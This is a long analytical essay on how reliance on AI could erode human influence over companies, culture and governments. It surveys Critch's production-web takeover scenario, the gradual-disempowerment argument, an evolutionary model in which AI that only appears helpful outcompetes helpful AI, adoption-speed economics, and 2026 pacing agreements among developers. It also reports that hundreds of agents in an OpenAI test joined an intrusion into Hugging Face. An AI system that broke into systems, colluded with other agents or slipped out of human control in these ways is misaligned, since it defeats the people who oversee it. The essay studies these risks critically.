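Industry leaders are nevertheless worried about their ability to keep up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces in his newsletter a joint statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and co-founders and chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They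 want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development.

Drexler's prediction could be correct in that situation and still offer little reassurance. The leaders of an AI company might keep the right to approve every research plan, as he expects, but no longer understand the plans well enough to refuse one. A slower pace would give them time to learn, but no company can make its rivals slow down.

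## How reliance on AI for coordination could weaken human influence

Rival AI companies could slow down together if they reached an agreement and could check that everyone kept it. Negotiating and monitoring agreements, matching buyers with sellers, and dividing work among a team are all coordination tasks, meaning they connect the choices of several people or organisations. AI services can increasingly do these tasks. Leaders could therefore keep every direction-setting decision, as Drexler predicts, and still lose influence because they could not carry them out without the AI systems that connect everyone else.

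### Why a shared system is hard to leave

A coordination service is harder to leave than an AI tool for judging insurance claims, because most of its value to each user comes from the other users. An insurer can stop using AI to judge claims even if its rivals continue.

Suppose 1,000 shippers and hauliers arrange freight through one AI exchange, and each gains $100 a year from access to each of the others. The exchange is worth $99,900 a year to each participant. A new exchange offers fairer rules, worth an extra $40,000 a year to every participant. If all 1,000 moved, each would be $40,000 a year better off. But a haulier that moved alone would have nobody to trade with and would be $59,900 a year worse off. Participants gain by moving only if at least 601 of them move together.

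Spare staff are a poor fallback when other companies coordinate through AI. A haulier could keep ten excellent human negotiators and still have nobody to negotiate with, because the shippers now deal only through their AI agents. If those agents settle contracts in seconds, a company that needs a day to reply will also miss the best loads.

However, this problem depends on how the systems connect as well as how many people use them. Telephone customers, for example, can change operator and still call everyone they know. If hauliers could use two exchanges at once, or if the exchanges had to pass offers to each other, a single haulier could leave an exchange without losing much.

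### AI agents that trade with each other

Programs have coordinated some markets for years. When a web page loads, advertisers' programs may bid for its ad space, and an auction program picks the winner before the reader sees the page. People set the budgets and the rules, but they don't approve each sale. Agents built on language models extend this kind of trade to deals that need conversation or judgement.

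Developers have already built much of what such agents need. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let an agent reach a resource, pay for it, and prove its identity and past conduct. The paper marks the question of who gets a resource when many agents want it as "Not yet answered". Economists have designed auctions to solve this problem for people. Without such a mechanism, deals between consumers' agents can systematically favour some agents over others, according to a simulation the paper cites. Whoever writes the allocation rules will therefore strongly influence who gains, even if the rules look like a technical detail.

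Markets of AI agents can also behave differently from markets of people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need, as car mechanics often do. In an earlier experiment with people, about 50% to 60% of sellers took part. Participation was generally higher among AI agents, often close to 100%, but far more of the trade went to a few sellers. If this happened in real markets, a slight preference among buyers' agents could decide which companies survive.

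*Diagon* (2026) describes an experimental market in which AI agents can hire each other. The system records each pair's past dealings, removes agents that lose money and copies those that succeed. The agents split into employers and contractors and formed lasting trading partnerships, although nobody had assigned them these roles. This is evidence that an organised market can develop among AI agents without a person planning it. The experimenters could change the rules at any time, so the result doesn't show that people would be unable to change such a market.

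### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how such a market might escape human control without any single AI seizing power.

1. Technology companies sell AI "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
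2. Companies that automate their decisions pull ahead, so others have to follow.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade mostly with each other, because they can agree deals faster. With robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. AI takes over engineering as well, including improvements to the management software. Almost all human workers leave, with generous retirement packages.
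5. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies. Auditors can no longer follow what they are doing.
6. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Company boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
7. People finally realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

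Critch then varies who does what in the scenario. In one variation, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of losing their customers, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax these rules to attract investment, and stricter countries either copy them or fall behind. The result is the same each time because competition keeps rewarding faster production, whoever supplies it. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person rejoins them. Similarly, making one company slow down would not stop the production web, because rivals would take that company's business.

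The story does not explain why the owners would lose the benefits. If each company's AI does what the shareholders want, the shareholders can take their profits and spend them on clean water. One possible explanation is that the shareholders told their AI to act fast and rarely consult them, because slower companies were losing business. Each AI would then be following its instructions even though all the shareholders would prefer every company to slow down, which is the same problem the accountancy firms had.

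The strength of this reply depends on how much human involvement slows a company's growth. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a twentieth of its profits on other things its owners care about and grows by 9.5%. After 20 years, the first company is only about 10% larger. But if waiting for human approval halves a company's growth to 5%, its unsupervised rival is two and a half times as large after 20 years. Competition is therefore more likely to remove people from decisions than to stop companies serving people at all. The last steps of the story also require something else, such as AI that no longer does what its owners want or owners who no longer know what to ask for.

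### How people influence the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to society as a whole. It claims that large institutions broadly serve people for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work and think for them, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively.

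Companies make what people want largely because people pay for it, and most people pay from their wages. Suppose households buy 70% of everything an economy produces. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, but wages lag behind and the households' share falls to 20%. Households could buy almost three times as much, but they would have far less influence over what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of influence from an absolute loss, in which people also become unable to meet their needs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model concerned lost sales and profits, but people could lose influence even while sales and profits were booming.

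Culture has depended on people to create ideas, choose among them and pass them on. A belief that badly harms the people who hold it tends to lose believers. AI can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with each reader, so an idea could spread because AI systems tend to produce and recommend it rather than because it helps anyone. This part of the argument is the hardest to test, since people also spread harmful ideas very effectively without AI.

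States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers, and those people can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building. A government that ran its offices and security forces with AI, and taxed AI companies instead of wages, would have less reason to fear such refusals. Political scientists have similarly argued that rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, although Norway was a strong democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one.

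These three parts of society normally correct each other. Voters can regulate companies, journalists can expose ministers, and customers can boycott a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one part to spread to the others through the same connections. Companies that no longer need many workers could spend more on lobbying and media. Changes in culture could then alter what people vote for, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies might hesitate to restrict them. Competition between countries would add to this reluctance, as in Critch's story.

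### Keeping authority while losing influence

An institution that relies on AI for coordination could keep its formal authority (the recognised right to decide) but lose much of its effective influence (the practical ability to change what happens). Suppose a parliament votes each year on a budget that AI services have prepared. The same services run the tax office, negotiate with suppliers and allocate hospital staff. Members can reject the budget, but the finance ministry has nobody who can write another one before the money runs out, so they pass it with small changes.

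*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. People can lose this ability without any AI gaining it. Someone in control must be able to change their goals, sense what is happening, decide, intervene, and cope with obstacles. Those who carry out parts of the plan must also have compatible goals. The imaginary parliament lacks control in this sense because it can set a goal but has no good way to intervene.

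Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another, just as a city's residents depend on the electricity grid but still choose what to build. The question is whether people could still change the systems that do the detailed work if their goals required it.

### Selection and human independence

Competition to deploy AI might leave too few people able to manage without it for society to keep it under control. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this as evolution. In the model, AI systems multiply when people deploy them, change through training and compete for computing power. Some running copies help people, which takes a fraction *c* of the resources they could use to spread, while self-directed copies use all of those resources to spread. Copies that spread faster become more common without needing to plan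 their own survival.

Copies of the same model can fail together. If people restore helpful copies first, helpfulness works as a kind of insurance. In the simplest case, people always recognise which copies are helpful, and AI cannot restore itself. Selection then favours a helpful share of *p*/*c*, up to 100%, where *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment. If *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%, a fifth of copies would be helpful. The share falls if people restore the wrong copies or if AI learns to restore itself.

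In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning to people. Someone who keeps the ability to live without AI has fewer offspring in normal times, by a fraction *c*ₕ. With probability *p*ₕ in each human generation, AI fails and only independent people have offspring. The long-run growth rate of a group in which a share *f* of people are independent is

*p*ₕ log[*f*(1 − *c*ₕ)] + (1 − *p*ₕ) log(1 − *c*ₕ*f*).

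More independence protects the group in a failure but slows its growth the rest of the time. These effects balance when *p*ₕ/*f* = (1 − *p*ₕ)*c*ₕ/(1 − *c*ₕ*f*), which gives *f* = *p*ₕ/*c*ₕ, again capped at 100%.

In the model, people control AI by penalising self-directed copies, for example by denying them computers. The penalty is the fraction of a copy's growth that people can prevent. It equals *f*π, where π is the largest penalty a fully independent population could impose. If people never misjudge a copy, helpful AI outgrows self-directed AI only when the penalty is larger than *c*, so control requires *f* to be above *c*/π. But selection sets *f* at *p*ₕ/*c*ₕ, and nothing ensures that this ratio is large enough.

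In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, *c*ₕ is 0.3, *c* is 0.2 and π is 0.5, so control requires more than 40% of people to be independent. The table uses their formula to calculate the share that selection would preserve. They estimate that a human generation spans 25 AI training cycles if each cycle takes a year, and 120 if each takes three months.

| Chance of AI failure per cycle | 25 cycles per human generation | 120 cycles per human generation |
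|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 74% | 100% |
| **0.2%** | 16% | 71% |
| **0.05%** | 4% | 19% |

As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people can control it, because independence is less often useful. Larger penalties do not always solve the problem. In another example, where *c* is 0.1 and people misjudge one copy in ten, penalties between about 12% and 56% favour AI that helps. Above that range, AI that only appears helpful does better, because people still penalise helpful copies that they misjudge.

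These results are weak evidence about real people. The model assumes that parents pass on their tendency to be independent, and that an AI failure leaves everyone who relies on AI without offspring. It also assumes that control depends on the people who remain independent, but a few well-trained inspectors might be enough. Schools and laws can change behaviour much faster than natural selection. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

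The formula is more plausible for a company with many branches. Suppose branches that can work without AI produce 10% less for the company to reinvest, and each year there is a 1% chance of an AI failure that destroys all the others. A company that maximised its long-run growth would keep a tenth of its branches independent of AI. It would have no reason to keep more, even if the public needed half of all its branches to survive a failure. Public authorities could require more independent branches, so the model is a reason not to leave the choice to each company.

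### Influence in single conversations

The best large-scale data on AI and loss of influence concern individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

- **Reality distortion:** the user could come to hold false beliefs, for instance because the AI confirms a delusion.
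- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the AI make decisions or write messages that ought to express the user's own values.

A Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" in each category. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. It rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe ratings in the other two categories were less common, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

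These rates measure the potential for distortion. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting that they had sent a message the AI wrote. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

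The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. This supports Drexler's warning that developers who compete on appeal may end up selling harmful advice. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who leaves feedback may also have changed.

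The study provides little evidence about institutions. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow a person over time, let alone a ministry or a market. Sharma and colleagues also define disempowerment by whether people's beliefs are accurate and their judgements and actions fit their values. A person can meet these conditions and still have no influence over their government. Similarly, an official who uses AI to write exactly the regulation she wants is not disempowered in this sense, even if her department could no longer write one without AI.

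Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study suggests a link between the two works. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects their members' values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want. The conversation data do not test this because they don't measure how well such teams compete.

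### Resistance and conflict

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing influence without much resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this is implausible because such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down. People notice that they are losing jobs or influence, form movements and demand new laws. They also act on what they expect, as when bank customers withdraw their money because of a rumour. The belief that very capable AI is coming could therefore cause a political upheaval before the AI arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

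This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. But resistance might not restore human influence. In a bank run, people also respond to what they expect, and their response makes the problem worse. Governments that fear falling behind may adopt AI faster, as Hegseth's strategy for the Pentagon shows. In Jedlička's own example, people chose to develop and use weapons, but their choices also created a military industry with its own political influence. Jedlička is therefore more convincing about which futures are possible than about how likely a good one is.

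Voters and owners have more direct ways to intervene. A parliament can ban a service or tax it, and a company's owners can dismiss its managers or switch off its software. The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that a government can still force a major change of AI provider. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners may lose power too. An owner who no longer understands the business needs AI advice on when to intervene, and one who intervenes often may lose to a rival who doesn't. The same applies to a government that competes with other countries.

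States still need soldiers, officials and taxes from wages, so voters have leverage and could act while it lasts. If organisations change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters may have decades to do so. The danger is greatest if each step looks harmless and people notice the combined effect only after the leverage has gone. That could happen, but people would easily notice a large loss of jobs, and it would probably come before states stopped needing their citizens.

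### AI as an aid to coordination

Drexler expects AI to make coordination easier for people. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes competing AI systems advising people, who then choose a plan. Separate systems carry out limited parts of the plan under review. Human organisations already divide work this way. They have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands every part of a spacecraft.

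This arrangement would help the imaginary parliament. It could ask three rival services for a budget and a fourth to criticise them all, so it would still have other plans if it rejected one. But the services might share a fault or work together against their users. Drexler argues that systems with opposing roles and different training are unlikely to collude. Lo and Zhao report that in a test at OpenAI, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. The test did not use the arrangement Drexler recommends, but it is a reason for caution because it shows that hundreds of agents can join in the same improper activity.

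AI could also help rivals keep agreements. In the accountancy example, a firm gains 1 million by adopting the tool while its rival waits. Suppose the two firms agree to wait, with a fine of 2 million for cheating. The agreement holds only if the chance of catching a cheat is above 50%. If human inspectors catch 30% of cheats and an AI monitor catches 80%, the monitor makes the agreement workable.

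Firms and governments often refuse inspections because inspectors would learn too much. Drexler's answer is structured transparency, a set of rules and tools that reveal particular facts while keeping others secret. An AI monitor could examine both accountancy firms' records and report only whether either had used the banned tool. The firms would have to trust the monitor, so each would need a way to test it. Otherwise they would be relying on a system that neither understood instead of on each other's honesty.

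Drexler also argues that AI changes what rivals have to gain from conflict. Suppose two countries each have 1 unit of wealth, and AI could raise the total from 2 to 2,000. If they share it equally, each gets 1,000. If one tries to dominate, it may get 1,800 or be left with its original 1. Drexler assumes that the value of wealth rises with its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same value. An equal share is then worth about 6.9, dominance 7.5 and failure 0. Trying to dominate is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 92%.

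This calculation assumes that countries want wealth for its own sake and that both expect the fair division to last. A country that fears attack also cares about having more than its rival, however rich both become. Drexler accepts this, which is why he combines the argument with verification and weapons useful only for defence. Unless governments prepared such agreements in advance, negotiations would move more slowly than the AI race the agreements were meant to control.

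Both sides of this dispute can agree that AI will handle much of society's coordination, but they differ over whether people will be able to question it, replace it and use it for their own purposes. Drexler has described a way for people to keep these abilities, but he hasn't shown that competition will lead anyone to pay for it. Rival advisers and independent monitors cost money, and a company that buys a single integrated service instead may act faster.

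### Observations that would separate the two sides

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the share of popular culture that it creates. These would provide early warning but, like many obvious measures, would not settle the question, because all three could also rise in Drexler's future. Observing what happens when people try to change something would be more informative.

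| Observation | If people are losing influence | If people are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| **Voters support a law that AI-run companies oppose** | The law fails, or the companies carry on much as before | The companies change what they do |
| **A better alternative to a shared AI system appears** | Users stay because nobody can organise a move | Large groups of users move together |
| **AI companies replace workers as the main source of tax** | Public spending follows voters' wishes less closely | Public spending follows them as closely as before |
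| **Officials reject an AI-written plan** | They have to accept a slightly different version | They can produce and carry out a real alternative |
| **Rivals gain access to AI monitoring** | They use AI to compete faster, and agreements stay rare | They make agreements that last |

A single case would prove little. A government may withdraw a law because it was bad, and users may stay with a system because they like it. Voters' wishes are also hard to interpret if AI has helped to form them, so researchers would need to know what people thought before AI advised them. The most useful cases are ones where people clearly want a change, have the legal power to make it and have tried for several years. If, for changes of similar difficulty, such attempts fail more often where AI does the coordination than where people do, the evidence for gradual disempowerment becomes much stronger.

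## Slowing adoption, keeping fallbacks, and the cost of adopting too late

People are more likely to succeed in changing course if they have kept some of the old way of working. Adopting AI slowly is one way to keep it, and gives people time to see what AI does before they commit. But waiting also has drawbacks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the choice of how quickly to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful and that some adopters will be unable to give up.

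### A two-year decision

Suppose a tax office can adopt an AI service now or wait a year. The service saves $10 million a year. There is a 20% chance that it has a serious fault, which will be discovered at the end of the first year whether or not this office uses it. If the office has adopted the service by then, there is a 50% chance that it cannot go back, because the staff who knew the old system have left. In that case, the office loses $200 million in the second year.

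In millions of dollars, the expected value of adopting now is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 0.5 × 200) = −2. If the office waits, it adopts only a service without the fault, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. More generally, let *b* be the yearly saving, *p* the chance of a fault, η the chance of being unable to go back and *h* the resulting loss. Adopting now then beats waiting by

*b* − *p*η*h*.

In this example, adopting now is better than waiting if the service would save the office more than $20 million a year or if the chance of a fault is below 10%. Waiting is also worse if a fault would only show up in use, because the office would face the same choice a year later and would have missed $10 million in savings. In that case a trial is better. If one of the office's ten districts adopts now and the others follow only if no fault appears, the expected value is $7 million, almost as much as if the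 office could find out about the fault without using the service.

### Slow adoption across an economy

Acemoglu and Lensman extend this comparison to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will at some point cause a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Sectors that use the technology then suffer yearly damage of δ times their output, and each has a chance η of being unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely:

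dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

Let *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ be the yearly output of a sector with the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη[*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is this year's gain, and the right side is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance of being stuck, times the value of everything lost afterwards. This is the tax office's comparison between *b* and *p*η*h*, repeated every year as μ falls.

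In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average if it is coming, half of all sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table shows how many years pass before the last sector should adopt under the adoption rule.

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
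|---|---|---|
| **Their illustration** | 43 | 59 |
| **Firms choose, and count only part of the damage** | 31 | 40 |
| **Discount rate of 5% instead of 4%** | 36 | 32 |
| **5% of sectors cannot switch back, instead of 50%** | 15 | 24 |

The first row contains the paper's most surprising result, that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if the distant future is very valuable, society loses little by comparison from a few decades of delay. But the third row shows that a small change in the discount rate can reverse this result. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that grows by 3.8% a year forever has a present value of 500 times the first year's damage. At 5%, the multiple is only 83, and society should finish adopting the faster-improving technology first. The paper also finds that when damage is smaller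 than output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Two other assumptions in the model favour waiting. One is that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so delay loses no output at first. The other is that society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that learning may require use, which would justify experiments in a few sectors. The model therefore supports slow adoption where mistakes are large and hard to undo, but its figures of 40 or 60 years are not a timetable for adopting AI.

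The second row assumes that each firm counts only the square root of the damage, so a firm in the worst sector counts 2.2 times output instead of 5. A tax on using the technology could correct this by charging firms for the expected damage they ignore, whereas the automation tax charges them for lost sales. In the worst sector with the slower technology, the tax on use would start at about 99% of output, practically a ban, and fall to 26% after 30 years without a disaster.

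A regulator would need a different tax for each sector, because a single rate delays everyone but cannot change who adopts first. This matters if the sectors that do the most harm suffer the least of that harm themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation that is profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. They suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait until the technology has been used safely for longer.

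The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after harm works better than restrictions beforehand in many situations. With liability, a regulator doesn't need to predict which sector will do the damage. But a bankrupt company can't pay the full damages, and a court's award doesn't restore a lost fallback.

### The case for adopting sooner

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Forethought researcher Lizka Vaintrob argues, by contrast, that slow adoption is risky for governments. If companies use AI much more than the US government does, regulators may not be able to follow what companies and their AI systems are doing. Officials may also be unable to check what AI companies say about their safety tests. In an emergency that AI has caused or accelerated, an agency without AI may respond too slowly to help.

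Vaintrob also argues that waiting may lead a government to adopt AI in the most dangerous way, in a rush during a crisis or under sudden political pressure. Agencies would then have less time to test systems, secure them or build their own. Adopting AI gradually now would reduce that risk. It could also improve the government's bargaining position, which Vaintrob expects to weaken as AI development concentrates in fewer companies.

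Vaintrob does not argue for adopting everything, and warns that steady use could make officials less alert to the risks or lead them to want more automation than they can safely handle. The article recommends measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff at higher salaries, simplifying procurement, improving security and testing AI before high-stakes use. It also suggests building emergency AI capacity outside government in case agencies remain behind.

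To include this argument in the tax office example, suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis in the first year, such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud, in which an office without AI would lose an extra $300 million. This adds $15 million to the expected cost of waiting. Adopting now becomes $5 million better than waiting, even though the service is as risky as before.

One objection is that a government that depends on AI has more to lose from restricting it. Vaintrob mentions that Microsoft can get away with bad practices because government offices rely heavily on its software, and AI companies could gain the same protection. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is weak evidence against this objection, because the department could switch to Claude's rivals, while a government that wanted to restrict all AI companies would have no rival to switch to.

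Government contracts also give AI companies more money to develop stronger models. This effect is probably small so far, since GenAI.mil's two million weekly users equal about 0.2% of ChatGPT's, though a government user may bring in more revenue than an average consumer.

A more serious objection is that governments fail to regulate AI because they don't want to, not because they lack the skill. President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and more AI in federal offices might not have changed his mind. Greater capability can also help a government do harm. Vaintrob's argument is therefore strongest for agencies that are already required to supervise AI but lack the tools, and weaker as a reason for general adoption.

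The claim that gradual adoption is safer than a later rush is also plausible but unproven. An agency might respond to a highly visible AI failure by using less AI rather than more. Gradual adoption can also remove the fallback, as it does at the hypothetical insurer whose assessors slowly lose their skills.

### Adopting with a tested fallback

Both sides could accept faster adoption if adopters kept a working fallback. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a fallback lowers η, the chance of being unable to switch back. In the last row of the table, where only 5% of sectors get stuck, the last sector should adopt after 15 years instead of 43, or 24 instead of 59. No other change in the table makes as big a difference.

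If a fallback cuts the tax office's chance of being stuck from 50% to 10%, adopting now is worth $14 million and waiting is still worth $8 million. The office should therefore be willing to pay up to $6 million over the two years to keep staff who can run the old system. Adopting now would also mean the office had the AI if the fraud crisis came.

*Radical Optionality* similarly recommends that governments build the capacity to govern AI now, because regulating too early can lock in bad rules and waiting too long can leave no chance to act. An agency that supervises AI companies should be able to check a company's claims without using that company's model.

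A fallback does not address critics' concerns about the money that contracts bring to AI companies, and it cannot undo harm that happens before the switch. If the AI service leaks every taxpayer's records, returning to the old system the next morning will not make those records private again. Irreversible harms like this are still a reason to wait or to run a small trial first.

### Agreements among developers

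Developers could also slow their work on more capable models. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this on 12 September 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed what a more capable group might do. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time for safety work.

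Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. For the second, he asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations.

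*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers need to slow down and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. But Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's policy chief, cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then been under way for several weeks.

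A waiver would let rivals make an agreement, but each would still gain by breaking it, just as either accountancy firm would gain by adopting its tool early. Evaluators would make cheating easier to detect, though detection deters a company only if a penalty follows. OpenAI's approach of matching commitments avoids the delay of getting a waiver and gives each company some assurance that the other is being careful, but either can withdraw when it falls behind.

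Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. That is a good reason to let someone other than the leader set the terms, though it doesn't make the safety concern false.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. They argue that slower improvement makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

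Stan notes that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements and contains no leaked documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own. But doing so puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Huamani also reports that senior staff from several leading companies signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing unilaterally.

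The risk of a lawsuit can stop an agreement before a court rules on it. Suppose two accountancy firms would each gain 1 million if both agreed to wait. If the agreement also gave each firm a 25% chance of having to pay 5 million in damages, the expected cost of 1.25 million would exceed the gain, and neither would sign. But the firms' subscribers also have an interest at stake, because an agreement to slow down would mainly harm them if the risks turned out to be small.

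### What antitrust law might allow

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

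Antitrust guidance could reduce the legal risk for companies that share test methods or warn each other about attacks. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more of this cooperation than the debate suggests. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favour a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security. Sharing test methods makes safety work less expensive, so companies are under less pressure to neglect it even if they keep competing.

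An agreement on speed is much harder to defend. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that the law lets regulators weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers. In that case, the court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe engineering.

Political support for an antitrust exemption is mixed. Senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the Trump administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", or keeping competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Companies could not get an equivalent waiver in the European Union, which abolished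 individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin).

### Choosing what to limit

An agreement also needs something to measure. The common limits OpenAI proposed in November would depend partly on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change the number by adjusting the training or the test. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

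Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored lower than its o3 model (137 against 149), even though it had a lower loss, which should indicate a stronger model. A limit on loss alone would therefore redirect the race more than slow it. Kaplan wants several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Better measures would help companies detect cheating, but would not remove the incentive to cheat.

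### Speed limits set by law

A law could remove that reward within one country, because a company that slowed down would know its domestic rivals had to slow down too. Developers would also have less use for clauses that let them relax their safeguards after a rival's release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

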